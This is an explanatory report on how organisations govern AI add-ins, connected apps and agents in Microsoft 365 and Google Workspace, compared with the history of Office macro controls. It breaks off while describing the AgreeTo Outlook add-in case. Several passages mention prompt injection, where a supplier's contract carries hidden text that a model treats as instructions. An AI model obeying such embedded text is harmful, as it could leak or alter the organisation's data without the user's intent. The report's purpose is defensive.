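# Enterprise controls over AI add-ins in office suites and cloud workspaces

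## What AI add-ins are and how they reach company documents

An AI add-in is software that applies a language model to the documents, emails and calendars an organisation keeps in its office suite. The two main suites are Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and Outlook, and Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and Drive. The term "AI add-in" covers four arrangements that can look alike on screen. A built-in assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, comes from the maker of the suite. A third-party add-in, such as Anthropic's Claude for Word, comes from another company and runs in a side panel. A connected app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT with its Google Drive app, works from outside the suite. An agent, such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, with little or no approval between steps.

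In every case the documents sit in a tenant, which is one organisation's own area of the cloud service, containing its users, data and settings. Microsoft creates one automatically when an organisation subscribes. Administrators can change settings for everyone in the tenant, while ordinary users can change only their own.

The four forms differ most clearly in how they handle a single request, for example when an employee receives a contract from a supplier and types "summarise this contract".

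### The built-in assistant

The employee has already signed in to Word with a work account, and Copilot uses that same sign-in. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, Copilot first grounds the request, which means it fetches relevant company material for the model to draw on. It fetches this material through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that software uses to read mail, files and chats in a tenant. Copilot then sends the request and the fetched text to the model. The model writes a summary, Copilot displays it in Word, and the exchange goes into the employee's chat history.

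The text that reaches the model may therefore include material from emails, chats, meetings, other files and the public web, as well as the contract. In September 2026 Microsoft described a switch in the Copilot app, called Work IQ, that lets users decide whether Copilot may refer to their work data. It is on by default for people with the paid Copilot licence. When it is off, Copilot can still use whatever the employee attaches.

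The model may run in one of several places. The default is Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI service, but Microsoft also uses subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf and under its contract terms. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, announced a setting for models that OpenAI runs itself. The setting was initially off on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that by 24 July those models were on for eligible commercial customers, though administrators can switch them off. Anthropic is another subprocessor. Microsoft advises organisations to check the status of each subprocessor because some are on by default. This check is particularly relevant to organisations that chose Copilot on the assumption that only Microsoft's computers would process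 their contracts.

Google's built-in assistant, Gemini, works in much the same way. Google explained in May 2026 that administrators can stop Gemini from searching Drive for background material, but that users can still ask about a document they have open. Turning off Drive as a source would therefore not prevent the contract summary.

### The third-party add-in

Claude for Word also appears in a panel beside the document, but the employee is now using two companies' services. Microsoft's *Office Add-ins platform overview* explains that an Office add-in has two parts. The manifest is a file that tells the suite the add-in's name, the permissions it requires and the web address its code loads from. The other part is a web application on the supplier's server. Word reads the manifest and adds a button. When the employee presses the button, Word loads the supplier's code into a browser window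 inside the panel, in a sandbox that separates the code from the rest of the computer.

The employee signs in to this panel with a Claude account, separately from the work account used to open Word. The permission to access the document belongs to the add-in. According to Anthropic's listing in Microsoft's store as of April 2026, the add-in can read and change the document and "can send data over the Internet".

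According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the add-in reads the open document's text, comments, tracked changes, footnotes, tables and bookmarks. In a contract under negotiation, the comments and tracked changes can be sensitive because they may record what the company was prepared to concede. The add-in sends the content it reads to Anthropic, where the model runs. The summary includes citations that the employee can click to reach the relevant clause. If the employee also asks for edits, the add-in can make them as tracked changes for the employee to accept or reject.

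The Word add-in cannot search the employee's other files by itself, so its reach is narrower than Copilot's. Two features widen it. Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook can share one conversation, so material from an inbox or a spreadsheet may enter a discussion of the contract. The add-in also supports connectors, which are links that let an assistant or agent read from or act in another service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI systems discover and call tools. Anthropic advises using the add-in only with trusted documents, because a file from a counterparty, such as a supplier's contract, may contain prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

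Organisations can also change where the model runs. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Microsoft 365 with third-party platforms* describes how to send requests through the customer's own gateway or its cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says prompts and answers then go only to the chosen platform, though the panel still loads from an Anthropic server and sends it usage data.

### The connected app

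Suppose instead that the contract is in Google Drive, and the employee asks ChatGPT in another browser tab to find and summarise it. This works without installing anything in the office suite or opening the document. ChatGPT needs Google's permission to fetch the file, which it gets through OAuth, a standard that lets users give an app access to their data without sharing their password.

When an employee selects Google Drive in ChatGPT, the browser opens a Google page where the employee signs in and sees a list of the access the app requests. Each item corresponds to a scope, a named permission in the OAuth grant. Either a user or an administrator may consent, which means granting the app those scopes. Google then issues the app a token, a digital credential that the app presents with later requests.

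The wording of scopes can be quite precise. xAI, whose assistant Grok has a similar Google Drive connector, lists four:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `drive.metadata.readonly` | Viewing titles, dates and folder structure |
| `drive.readonly` | Reading the content of files |
| `drive` | Creating and changing files (optional) |
| `userinfo.email` | Identifying the Google account |

Summarizing a contract requires the file's content, so the first scope is too narrow and the third is broader than necessary. Even the second gives access to every file the account can open, not just the contract.

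In a managed organisation, the employee's consent is often not enough. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, describes two administrator roles, which different people may hold. The ChatGPT administrator decides which actions are available, such as reading or updating a file. The Google Workspace administrator decides whether OpenAI's app may have the scopes those actions require. The employee's account must also be able to open the file. If any of these conditions is not met, the request fails, sometimes with an error that does not identify the missing scope.

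When the request succeeds, text from the contract passes from Google to OpenAI, and the summary appears in ChatGPT. OpenAI states that disconnecting Google Drive ends access through that connection but does not delete existing chats or saved memories, which may still contain copied text. Claude has a Google connector of the same type, and Anthropic stores the retrieved data on its own servers along with the chat.

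### The agent

If the employee asked only for a summary, Copilot Cowork would produce something close to what Copilot produces. When the employee adds "and send it to the finance team with a meeting invitation for Thursday", Cowork creates a document in the company's cloud storage, an email in colleagues' inboxes and an entry in their calendars. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, from June 2026, it plans the steps, loads the skills it needs (for example, those for email and scheduling) and carries out each step in turn, showing its progress in the conversation. It works under the employee's sign-in and within the employee's Microsoft 365 permissions.

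Before a sensitive action, Cowork pauses and shows a preview for the employee to approve or cancel. Microsoft's examples of sensitive actions are sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files. Reading is not among them, so an agent may read many files before it first asks for approval. The employee can also choose not to be asked again about similar actions for the rest of the conversation. Cowork can also run scheduled prompts, so an employee could request a summary of new contracts every Monday and be away when the work starts.

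The models behind an agent change quickly. The June card named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. By mid-November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reported that Cowork had gained OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the previous week, so an organisation that tested Cowork in June had tested it with a different set of models. In early access, Cowork could also divide a complex task among several models working side by side.

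### Why an assistant inherits its user's access

Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT's Drive app and Cowork can reach whatever their user can reach, and nothing more. They request files under the user's identity, so the file service applies the same check as if the user had clicked on the file. The organisation does not need a second set of permissions for the AI, and an employee cannot use the assistant to open a colleague's private files.

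An assistant can normally open everything its user can, whether or not the task requires it. Administrators and colleagues set file permissions with human readers in mind. If somebody shared a folder of salary data with the whole company five years ago, most employees would never come across it, but an assistant searching on their behalf may well find it, and the permission check will let it open the folder.

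An AI tool's access can be narrower or broader than its user's. Claude for Word starts with only the open document, and OAuth scopes can limit a connected app to reading. Some protections also restrict the software more than the user. Gemini will not retrieve a file that the user can view but not download, print or copy, and Cowork cannot read encrypted files. A shared connector can instead give people access beyond their own. Anthropic offers one for team channels that lets anyone in the channel ask Claude about whatever the connected Google account can access. If a manager connects their own work account, everyone in the channel can ask about anything the manager can see in Drive, Calendar and Gmail. Anthropic therefore recommends a dedicated account, which has no access until someone shares specific folders with it.

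### Products on offer in late 2026

At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, Microsoft made a new Copilot home screen generally available (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). The screen combines Chat, the question-and-answer assistant, with Cowork, and Copilot may suggest moving a complex request from one to the other. Google introduced its Gemini agent on 8 October. Kurian (2026) described it in *Gemini at Work 2026* as a single agent that works directly inside Gmail, Drive, Docs and the other Workspace apps. Anthropic's add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint are generally available, and its Outlook add-in launched as a public beta (Anthropic, *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*).

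These releases make assistants and agents harder to tell apart, since an employee can now ask a question and then delegate a task in the same window. The controls are arriving more slowly. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's conference announcements and found only 76 generally available. Most of the new tools for governing agents were still in preview. Administrators may therefore be able to test an announced control before they should rely on it.

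### Where an organisation can intervene

An organisation can intervene at six points along the path of the contract request. The first is installation. Microsoft's *Get started with the integrated apps portal* describes the page where administrators deploy add-ins and agents to everyone or to chosen groups. The next is consent, where an administrator can approve or refuse the scopes an app requests. Control over content depends on file permissions, labels such as "Confidential", and data-loss prevention (DLP) rules, which detect sensitive material and block or record its movement or processing.

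An organisation can control traffic, the route text takes to the model, by switching off a subprocessor or sending requests through its own gateway. At the point of action, it can require approval before an email goes out or disable the actions that change files. The audit log records who or what took each action, on which data, and when. Its coverage varies by product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude for Word activity does not appear in its Enterprise audit logs, although a separate compliance interface includes the sessions.

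Some kinds of AI add-in don't pass through every control point. A built-in assistant comes with the suite and shows the employee no OAuth consent screen, so controlling it depends largely on the content controls. Claude for Word reads the open contract through Word, so a rule about Google or Microsoft scopes would not stop it. ChatGPT's Drive app is not installed in the office suite as an add-in, so a list of approved add-ins has no effect on it.

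## How organisations learned to control macros and older add-ins

Office documents could carry other people's code long before AI add-ins arrived. A macro is a small program stored inside an Office file, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language that comes with Office. A user can write or record a macro, then run it to automate a repetitive task such as formatting a monthly report. Older add-ins extended Office with compiled code, which has already been translated into instructions for the processor. Microsoft and its customers spent more than two decades learning to control both.

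### Why code in a document was dangerous

Macros put programs inside documents, which people share far more freely than standalone programs. A macro ran with the rights of whoever opened the file, so it could read, delete or send anything that person could. It could also start automatically. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes specially named functions, such as `Document_Open`, that Word runs as soon as a file opens.

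Macro viruses for Word appeared as early as 1995, but the Melissa virus spread much faster than its predecessors. CERT/CC (1999), a computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, received the first reports on the afternoon of Friday 26 March 1999 and described how the virus worked. It arrived as a Word document attached to an email with the subject "Important Message From", followed by the name of a real person. If the victim opened the document with macros enabled, the macro lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without warning. It then sent the same email to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read, and if an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list received a copy. It also infected the template on which Word bases new documents, so files the victim wrote afterwards carried the virus too, and Melissa could leak them by mailing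 them out.

Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers by Monday 29 March, according to an FAQ that CERT/CC (1999) published in May. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. CERT/CC knew of no new software flaw that the virus exploited. Melissa used features that Word and Outlook made available to every macro, so fixing a bug would not have stopped it.

### What each control checks

The controls available in 1999 were mostly warning prompts. Word 97 had a checkbox for macro virus protection, and Word 2000 had three security levels. High ignored macros unless they came from a signer the user trusted, Medium displayed a prompt, and Low ran everything. Such a prompt checks only that the file contains code, so the user has to judge whether the code is safe, with little to go on except the document itself, which the attacker wrote. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro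 World* (2022) explains that attackers typically persuaded recipients that the content was important and that they had to enable macros to see it. Many organisations also loosened Microsoft's safer default settings so that legitimate macros, such as those in templates, would keep working, according to *Factsheet Office macros* from NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cyber security centre.

A digital signature lets Office check who signed a macro and whether anyone has changed it since. Office runs the macro without a prompt if the computer lists the signer as a trusted publisher. The signature doesn't show what the macro does. The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* warns that trusting a publisher means running every macro validly signed with the same certificate, and that this trust applies across Windows. Someone who steals a signing certificate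 can therefore run macros on every computer that trusts it.

When a folder is designated as a trusted location, Office runs the macros in any file there, whoever wrote them, so the protection depends on who can save files in that folder. In its advice on meeting Australian government rules, Microsoft recommends trusted publishers instead.

Protected View opens files from risky sources as read-only, with macros switched off, until the user chooses to edit. It works only when Office detects the risk, which Office sometimes failed to do. *Office for Mac's Top Security Setting Makes It Less Secure*, a Tom's Guide article, reported that Excel opened files in SYLK, an old spreadsheet format, outside Protected View even when they contained a hidden macro.

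Administrators can use Windows group policy to fix settings on all of an organisation's computers at once, instead of leaving the decision to each user. For Office 2016, Microsoft added a policy to block macros in high-risk files, such as those downloaded from the internet or emailed from outside the organisation. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft tightens Office 2016 security with anti-macro measures*, employees could not leave Protected View in such a file. Organisations could thus have had 2022's main protection years earlier, but only if an administrator knew about the policy and switched it on separately for each Office application. As of 2025, policies work only with the enterprise edition of Microsoft 365 Apps, so companies on the business edition depend on Microsoft's defaults.

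### The Mark of the Web and the 2022 default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would change that default and block VBA macros in files from the internet. It had announced a similar step in October 2021 for Excel 4.0 macros, an older type specific to Excel. The VBA change reached preview users on 12 April 2022. On 6 July Microsoft paused it without giving a reason, and Practical 365's *The Dangers of Macros* assumed that large customers had objected. The rollout resumed on 27 July, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported. Organisations on the slowest update schedule received the change in January 2023, and the planning application Project only in August 2024. The block applies to Office on Windows, but not on Macs, on phones or in a browser.

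The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to a file from an untrusted source, such as a browser download or an email attachment. The tag contains a number for the zone the file came from:

| Number | Zone |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user's own computer |
| 1 | Local intranet |
| 2 | Trusted sites |
| 3 | Internet |
| 4 | Restricted sites |

By default, Windows tags only files from the internet and from restricted sites. When a user opens a tagged file that contains macros, Office goes through a fixed order of checks:

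1. If the file is in a trusted location, Office runs the macros.
2. If a trusted publisher signed the macros, Office runs them.
3. If the organisation has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in this same file before the 2022 change, Office runs them.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

In versions that customers buy once, such as Office 2019, the fourth check comes before the third, so an employee's earlier click can override the administrator's policy. Before the change, the last step usually showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button. The new banner has only a "Learn More" button. A user can still open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", unless a policy forbids it, but this takes several deliberate steps.

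The tag records only where a file came from, and it is easily lost. Drives in the older FAT32 format cannot store it, and files that OneDrive copies to a computer or that a user opens from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App" do not have it. Without the tag, the default block has no effect, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's account and puts a document in a shared library may face only the old warning prompt.

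### What happened to macro attacks

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for threats, counted attack campaigns by the type of file attached. Between October 2021 and June 2022, campaigns using macros fell by about 66%, while those using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that campaigns using container files grew from about 70 in October to nearly 200 in June.

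The decline began before most users had the VBA block, which only began its general rollout on 27 July. The figures up to June therefore reflect the Excel 4.0 change, the preview and attackers' preparations for what Microsoft had announced. They also come from one company's analysis of selected campaigns, and a single large criminal group can change them noticeably. For instance, use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy. Later data strengthen the evidence for a decline. A second Proofpoint analysis ran to March 2023, and CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) quoted its finding that macros had "barely made an appearance" in 2023. Proofpoint counted methods rather than victims, so its figures do not show whether fewer organisations were infected.

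Attackers moved first to container files, such as ISO disk images and RAR archives. Windows tagged the container when the user downloaded it, but not the document inside, so Office showed only the old prompt for macros in that document. A container could also hold a shortcut that launched malware without a macro. Microsoft fixed part of the ISO problem in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups then used ISO files much less. Some turned to HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malware in the victim's browser, and others to PDF files with malicious links. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried up to six methods in a month.

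This constant switching suggests that the block made attackers' work harder. Proofpoint researchers Selena Larson and Joe Wise found that attackers had no reliable replacement for macros, according to Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023). But email attacks continued. SANS reports that in 2025 one of the most prominent groups Proofpoint tracks adopted ClickFix. This technique tricks people into running a harmful command themselves, so macro settings don't affect it.

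Compiled Excel add-ins, known as XLL files, were another route. An XLL is an ordinary Windows code library with a different file extension. Double-clicking it starts Excel, which runs the library's `xlAutoOpen` function. Excel displayed a warning first, but many users ignored it. Cisco Talos searched samples going back to 2010 and found no malicious XLL before July 2017. Use remained sporadic until late 2021, when widely sold malware such as Dridex and FormBook began to arrive this way. Journal of Accountancy's *Cyberattacks via Excel add-ins jump nearly 600%* reported a rise of 588% in one quarter, as measured by HP Wolf Security. The rise was from a small base, and in mid-2022 Proofpoint still saw far fewer XLLs than container files or macros. The surge came before Microsoft announced the VBA block, so the block cannot have started it.

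Microsoft responded with the same remedy. Alemayehu (2023) explained in *Block untrusted XLL add-ins by default* that users could no longer enable an XLL from the internet with one click. The change did not affect add-ins from Microsoft's store, because these are web-based.

### Government guidance

The Australian government has ranked the options since well before the default changed. The table comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Restricting Microsoft Office macros* (2012), last updated in November 2023:

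| Approach | Security benefit | Friction for the business | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable all macros | Very high | High | Low |
| Allow macros signed by trusted publishers | High | Medium | High |
| Allow macros from trusted locations | High | High | High |
| Let users decide, with extra safeguards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Let users decide, without safeguards | Low | Low | None |
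| Enable all macros | None | None | Low |

The centre wants macros disabled for everyone without a demonstrated business need for them. It rates leaving the choice to users poorly because the centre considers it unrealistic to expect them to make the right security decision every time.

Under the guidance, when an organisation does need a macro, assessors who did not write it check it before anyone signs it or puts it in a trusted location. They check whether the business needs it, whether a trusted party supplied it, and whether it is free of malicious code. They need training in VBA to answer the last question. The Melissa virus, for example, did not appear in Word's list of macros, because its code was visible only in the separate Visual Basic editor. The centre adds that an organisation should ideally accept only signing certificates that it controls itself, so that the theft of a supplier's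 certificate does not expose it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends macro controls as one of several defences against malware. Its guidance, *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks*, tells organisations to "disable or constrain scripting environments and macros", but also to assume that some malware will get through, and therefore to let only trusted applications run and to keep offline backups. This approach suits the period after 2022 better than macro settings alone, because a list of trusted applications can also stop malware that arrives through a shortcut or a disk image.

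### From compiled code to web add-ins

Blocking untrusted files did not change what an approved add-in could do to the computer. Besides XLLs, companies had long used COM and VSTO add-ins, two Microsoft technologies for compiled extensions to Office on Windows. Microsoft's *Office Add-ins* lists their risks, including malware, unauthorised access and code that stays on the machine and is hard to detect. It advises organisations to start moving away from these add-ins and from VBA macros.

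The replacement is the sandboxed web add-in, such as Claude for Word. Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins*, as of about 2024, describes how the sandbox works on Windows. The add-in's page runs in a separate process from Word or Excel and can reach the document only through a programming interface that Office controls. Office also refuses any call that exceeds the permission level in the add-in's manifest. For example, an add-in with the `WriteDocument` permission can insert text but cannot read existing text. Only an administrator can install an Outlook add-in that reads and changes the whole mailbox.

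This design fixed much of what had made Melissa and malicious XLLs harmful. A web add-in has no general right to change security settings, install programs or read files elsewhere on the computer, and it is easy to remove. Microsoft has also begun to withdraw support for older add-ins. Its *Develop Outlook add-ins for the new Outlook on Windows (preview)* states that the new Outlook does not support COM or VSTO add-ins.

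The documents themselves gained less protection, because most web add-ins can still read or change whatever document or email is open. A web add-in's code can also change after it is approved. A macro's signature ties approval to one exact version, but an add-in's manifest points to a web address, and whoever controls that address can later replace the code there. An attacker did this with AgreeTo, an abandoned Outlook add-in.

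### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two of the three questions for Australian assessors apply to Claude for Word much as they would to a macro. An organisation can decide whether it needs the add-in and whether it trusts Anthropic as a supplier. The question about malicious code is harder to apply. An assessor could read all the code in the panel and find nothing wrong, because the behaviour that matters depends on how the model responds to the text it is given. An add-in that summarises one contract correctly may follow a prompt injection in the next, with no change to its code.

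Macros and older add-ins were not perfectly predictable either. In August 2022 Cisco Talos found an XLL add-in, attached to an email that claimed to be from the Budapest police, that downloaded a program from a web address. The address first supplied one kind of malware and later two others, so the same file had different effects on different days. But someone who inspected the file could see that it downloaded and ran a program, and could reject it for that reason. A model has no equivalent line of code to find. Testers can try a model on many documents, but they learn only how it behaves on similar ones.

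Signing loses much of its value for the same reason. A signed manifest would prove which company supplied an add-in, but the company can replace the model behind it without changing the manifest. Copilot Cowork's models changed in this way between June and November 2026.

The 2022 block is harder still to copy. Office can switch off a macro and leave the document readable because the code and the text are separate parts of the file. A model receives any hidden instructions as part of the text it has to summarise, so software can't withhold them without first identifying them. A tag like the Mark of the Web could still help by letting software recognise that a contract came from outside and refuse to send email or change other files after the model has read it. The tag would have to survive copying and pasting, unpacking and synchronisation, which the Mark of the Web often did not.

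The experience with warning prompts applies to AI almost unchanged. Anthropic advises using its add-in only with trusted documents, which leaves the employee to judge each file. The Australian guidance rates that approach lower than any other except enabling all macros. Cowork's approval previews give the employee more to judge by, but they come with an option to skip later previews, much as one click on the old "Enable Content" button made Office trust a file from then on.

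## Approving which add-ins and agents may be installed

An allowlist is a list of approved apps, chosen by an administrator rather than by each employee, that blocks all others. Google Workspace has an allowlist for its app store. In Microsoft 365, an administrator has to build the equivalent from several settings, because Word add-ins, Outlook add-ins and agents each have their own. Neither Google's allowlist nor Microsoft's settings cover outside services that employees connect through OAuth without using a store.

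### Add-ins in the Microsoft 365 admin center

The admin center is the website where administrators manage a Microsoft 365 tenant. Deploying an add-in there means preinstalling it for chosen people. Microsoft's *Deploy and manage Office Add-ins through the integrated apps portal* gives these steps:

1. Open Settings, then Integrated apps, and select "Get apps".
2. Find the add-in, select "Get it now" and accept its permissions.
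3. Select "Deploy" and choose the entire organisation, specific users or groups, or "Just me" for a test.
4. Review the permissions again. If the add-in needs consent, a global administrator has to give it.
5. Finish the deployment. The add-in may take up to 24 hours to appear.

To change who has the add-in, the administrator selects it in the same list and edits its users. To withdraw it, the administrator opens its Configuration tab and selects "Remove". Only the person who deployed the add-in or a global administrator can remove it, so if that person is away, a malicious add-in stays in place until a global administrator removes it.

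The roles divide the work as follows, according to Microsoft's guide to the portal and its May 2026 page on agents:

| Role | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Global administrator | Manage everything in the portal and give consent |
| Exchange administrator | Deploy add-ins and manage the ones they deployed |
| Azure application administrator | Manage apps that work across several Microsoft 365 applications |
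| AI administrator | Manage agents |
| Global reader | View agents and their settings, but not change them |

Microsoft advises organisations to keep the global administrator role for emergencies, but deploying an add-in that needs consent to use Microsoft Graph requires a global administrator.

### The Office Store setting

An administrator can create an allowlist of add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint by turning off employees' access to the Office Store, which Microsoft now calls Microsoft Marketplace, and deploying only approved add-ins. Deploying an add-in does not by itself stop employees from installing others. The store setting is under Settings > Org settings > "User owned apps and services". As of July 2025, Microsoft said that with the store turned off, an employee might still obtain an add-in from its web catalogue but could not run it in Office. Administrators could still deploy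 add-ins from the store.

This setting does not cover Outlook, where installation depends on roles in Exchange, Microsoft's mail service. Separate roles let users install store add-ins, custom add-ins, and add-ins that read and change the whole mailbox. Microsoft's *Specify the administrators and users who can install and manage add-ins* describes how to stop everyone on the default policy from installing any. AgreeTo was an Outlook add-in, so turning off only the Office Store would not have blocked it.

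The store setting may also have been unreliable. An administrator posting as CGXD (2026), in *Unable to remove Office Store applicaitons in admin center*, reported in April that the setting had worked one day and disappeared the next. This is one person's account, and Anthropic's instructions from November still refer to the setting. A reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site suggested using the separate option to block the store in Cloud Policy, a service for managing Office settings.

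### Approving agents

Agents have a separate page. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026, an administrator opens Agents, then "All agents", and filters the list by the status "Available". The administrator then selects an agent, selects "Install", chooses the agent's users, reviews the permissions it requests, selects "Grant admin consent" and finishes the deployment.

The other actions do not work on every agent:

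| Action | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall | Removes an installed agent from its users | Applies to agents from Microsoft and outside publishers |
| Block | Stops everyone in the tenant from using the agent | Affects only Copilot Chat if someone built the agent in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry |
| Delete | Permanently removes the agent and its files | Applies to agents built with Agent Builder, Copilot's own tool for making agents |

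Blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry does not necessarily stop people from using it within that product. SharePoint is Microsoft's service for shared documents and sites, and Foundry is its platform for developers.

General settings determine what employees can find for themselves. An administrator can separately allow agents built by Microsoft, by the organisation and by external publishers. Microsoft gives all users access to agents by default, subject to existing app policies. Agents that use MCP, which arrived in late 2025, were also on by default for all tenants, and employees could install them directly from the store. An organisation that wants an allowlist for agents therefore has to change the defaults. Microsoft scheduled for July 2026 a process for employees to request Microsoft-built agents that their organisation has not made available.

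Employees can also upload their own agents and plugins. *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that Microsoft added on 25 September 2026 to control uploads of advanced packages. An AI administrator can allow these uploads for everyone, for chosen users or groups, or for nobody, under Copilot > Settings > All settings > Advanced package uploads. A package counts as advanced if it contains an MCP server or an agent with actions, which let the agent do things in other services. The setting does not affect agents that consist only of instructions, which count as basic.

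It is sensible to treat agents with actions differently from those with instructions alone, because agents with actions can change company data, while the others mainly change how Copilot answers. But Microsoft left the permissive option in place for tenants whose administrators made no choice by 25 October, so every user in those tenants can still upload advanced packages to Copilot and Cowork.

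### Merging Microsoft's consoles

For years, administrators managed many of the same apps in both the Microsoft 365 admin center and the Teams admin center, and the settings could conflict. Microsoft has updated its notice about merging the two sets of settings, *Unified management of app and agent availability and installation* (2024), 30 times, most recently in November 2026.

The merger began in late September 2025 with tenants that had never changed the default settings. Tenants that had changed them can now use a wizard in the Teams admin center that lists the differences and helps the administrator resolve them. Nothing changes in those tenants until the administrator acts. Microsoft plans to merge the remaining tenants automatically and has promised at least 60 days' notice, but it had not set a date by 18 November 2026.

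After a tenant merges its rules on who may use an app, its records of who has the app installed merge within 24 to 48 hours. Installations made through the older Teams setup policies do not carry over, so administrators need to check those separately. The Office Store setting and the Exchange roles still apply to ordinary Office add-ins. If a developer converts an add-in into an app that works across Microsoft 365, administrators manage it through the newer controls.

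### The Google Workspace Marketplace allowlist

Google's process is shorter. According to Google's *Set whether users can install Marketplace apps*, an administrator with the Marketplace privilege goes to Apps > Google Workspace Marketplace apps > Apps list in the Admin console and selects "User Install Settings". The administrator can then let users install any app, only apps on the allowlist, or none. This can be set for a department or a group, and the group's setting takes priority. Another option allows all apps the organisation built itself, even if they are not on the allowlist.

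Comeen's *Google Workspace Marketplace Settings*, a help page from a workplace software company, shows how to add an app to the allowlist. The administrator selects "Allowlist app", searches for the app, selects "Allow users to install this app" and chooses everyone or particular groups or departments. According to Willamette University's *Google Workspace Marketplace Apps*, a user who tries to install an app that is not on the allowlist sees a refusal message and can ask the university's IT department to add it.

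The allowlist doesn't affect users whose setting lets them install any app, according to Google's *Manage the Marketplace app allowlist for your organization* (August 2026). An administrator could therefore build a careful list that doesn't apply to much of the company. An approved app may also fail to work, because Google's separate controls on API access override the allowlist.

As of March 2026, according to Google, restricting an add-on, Google's equivalent of an add-in, blocked new installations and also stopped the add-on from running for people who had already installed it. The restriction also disabled the add-on's triggers, which start it automatically.

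### Deploying Claude to one department

Suppose a company wants only its legal department to have Claude for Microsoft 365. Following Anthropic's instructions, the administrator first turns on access to the Office Store, then opens Integrated apps, finds the add-in and assigns it to the legal department's group.

With the store on, however, people in other departments can install Claude for Word themselves. The add-in is available on Anthropic's individual plans as well as its business plans, so they could use it with a personal account outside the company's contract. Leaving the store off would prevent this. Microsoft says the setting does not affect add-ins that an administrator deploys, but Anthropic warns that these add-ins may not appear for users when the store is off.

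Anthropic's workaround is a custom manifest. The administrator downloads the file from Anthropic, selects "Upload custom apps" in the admin center, uploads it as an Office add-in and assigns it to the legal group. The administrator can then keep the store closed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and use the Exchange roles to close it for Outlook.

Microsoft's portal deploys add-ins to top-level groups but not to people in groups nested inside them. If the contract lawyers belong to a separate group within Legal, they will not receive the add-in. The portal also cannot deploy to dynamic distribution groups, whose membership updates automatically.

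Another problem affects companies that use Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service that gives administrators their powers only when they need them. Anthropic reports that the Integrated apps page does not recognise a role activated this way, so the deployment fails. The workaround is to use an account with a permanently active role, which the service is meant to avoid.

### What store review and certification examine

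Administrators rarely test every part of an add-in themselves and rely partly on checks by others. Microsoft's store certification policies (Microsoft, 2024) require an Office add-in to work on the platforms it supports, use an encrypted connection and avoid unreasonably high permissions. It must not make unexpected changes to documents or ask for a Microsoft password outside an approved OAuth sign-in. Its manifest must point to a valid web address, and its developer must keep developing or supporting it until it leaves the store.

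Microsoft has stricter rules on web addresses for a newer category, apps and agents for Microsoft 365 and Copilot. Their calls to an MCP server must go directly to the developer's own verified domain, without redirection. With a few exceptions, their manifests may not list domains the developer doesn't control. Developers must also provide working test accounts for as long as the product is in the store, so that Microsoft can keep checking it.

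Two further programmes examine the supplier more closely:

| Check | Who makes it | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store review | Microsoft | The manifest, permissions, functions and store listing | At submission, with continuing checks for the newer category |
| Publisher Attestation | The developer | More than 80 factors in security, data handling and compliance | Every year |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | An independent assessor | The security of the app and its hosting, data handling and privacy, with a penetration test | Every year |

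Attestation is the weaker of the two programmes. Microsoft says most developers can complete the questionnaire in an hour or less, and that its analysts check the answers for completeness and consistency but do not independently verify them. According to Microsoft, certification involves an audit against controls drawn from established security standards and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification* describes the company's work as Microsoft's appointed assessor.

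Certification can also replace an administrator's review of each app. In early 2026 Microsoft introduced rules in the Teams admin center that automatically make certified apps available if they meet the organisation's conditions on permissions and publishers. This saves work, but an app can then reach employees without anyone in the organisation having looked at it.

### The AgreeTo case

AgreeTo was a real meeting-scheduling tool. Its developer published the Outlook add-in in December 2022, and Microsoft reviewed and signed the manifest. The manifest gave the address `outlook-one.vercel.app`, on Vercel, a web host used by many developers. It also requested `ReadWriteItem`, a permission to read and change email, which was appropriate for a scheduling tool.

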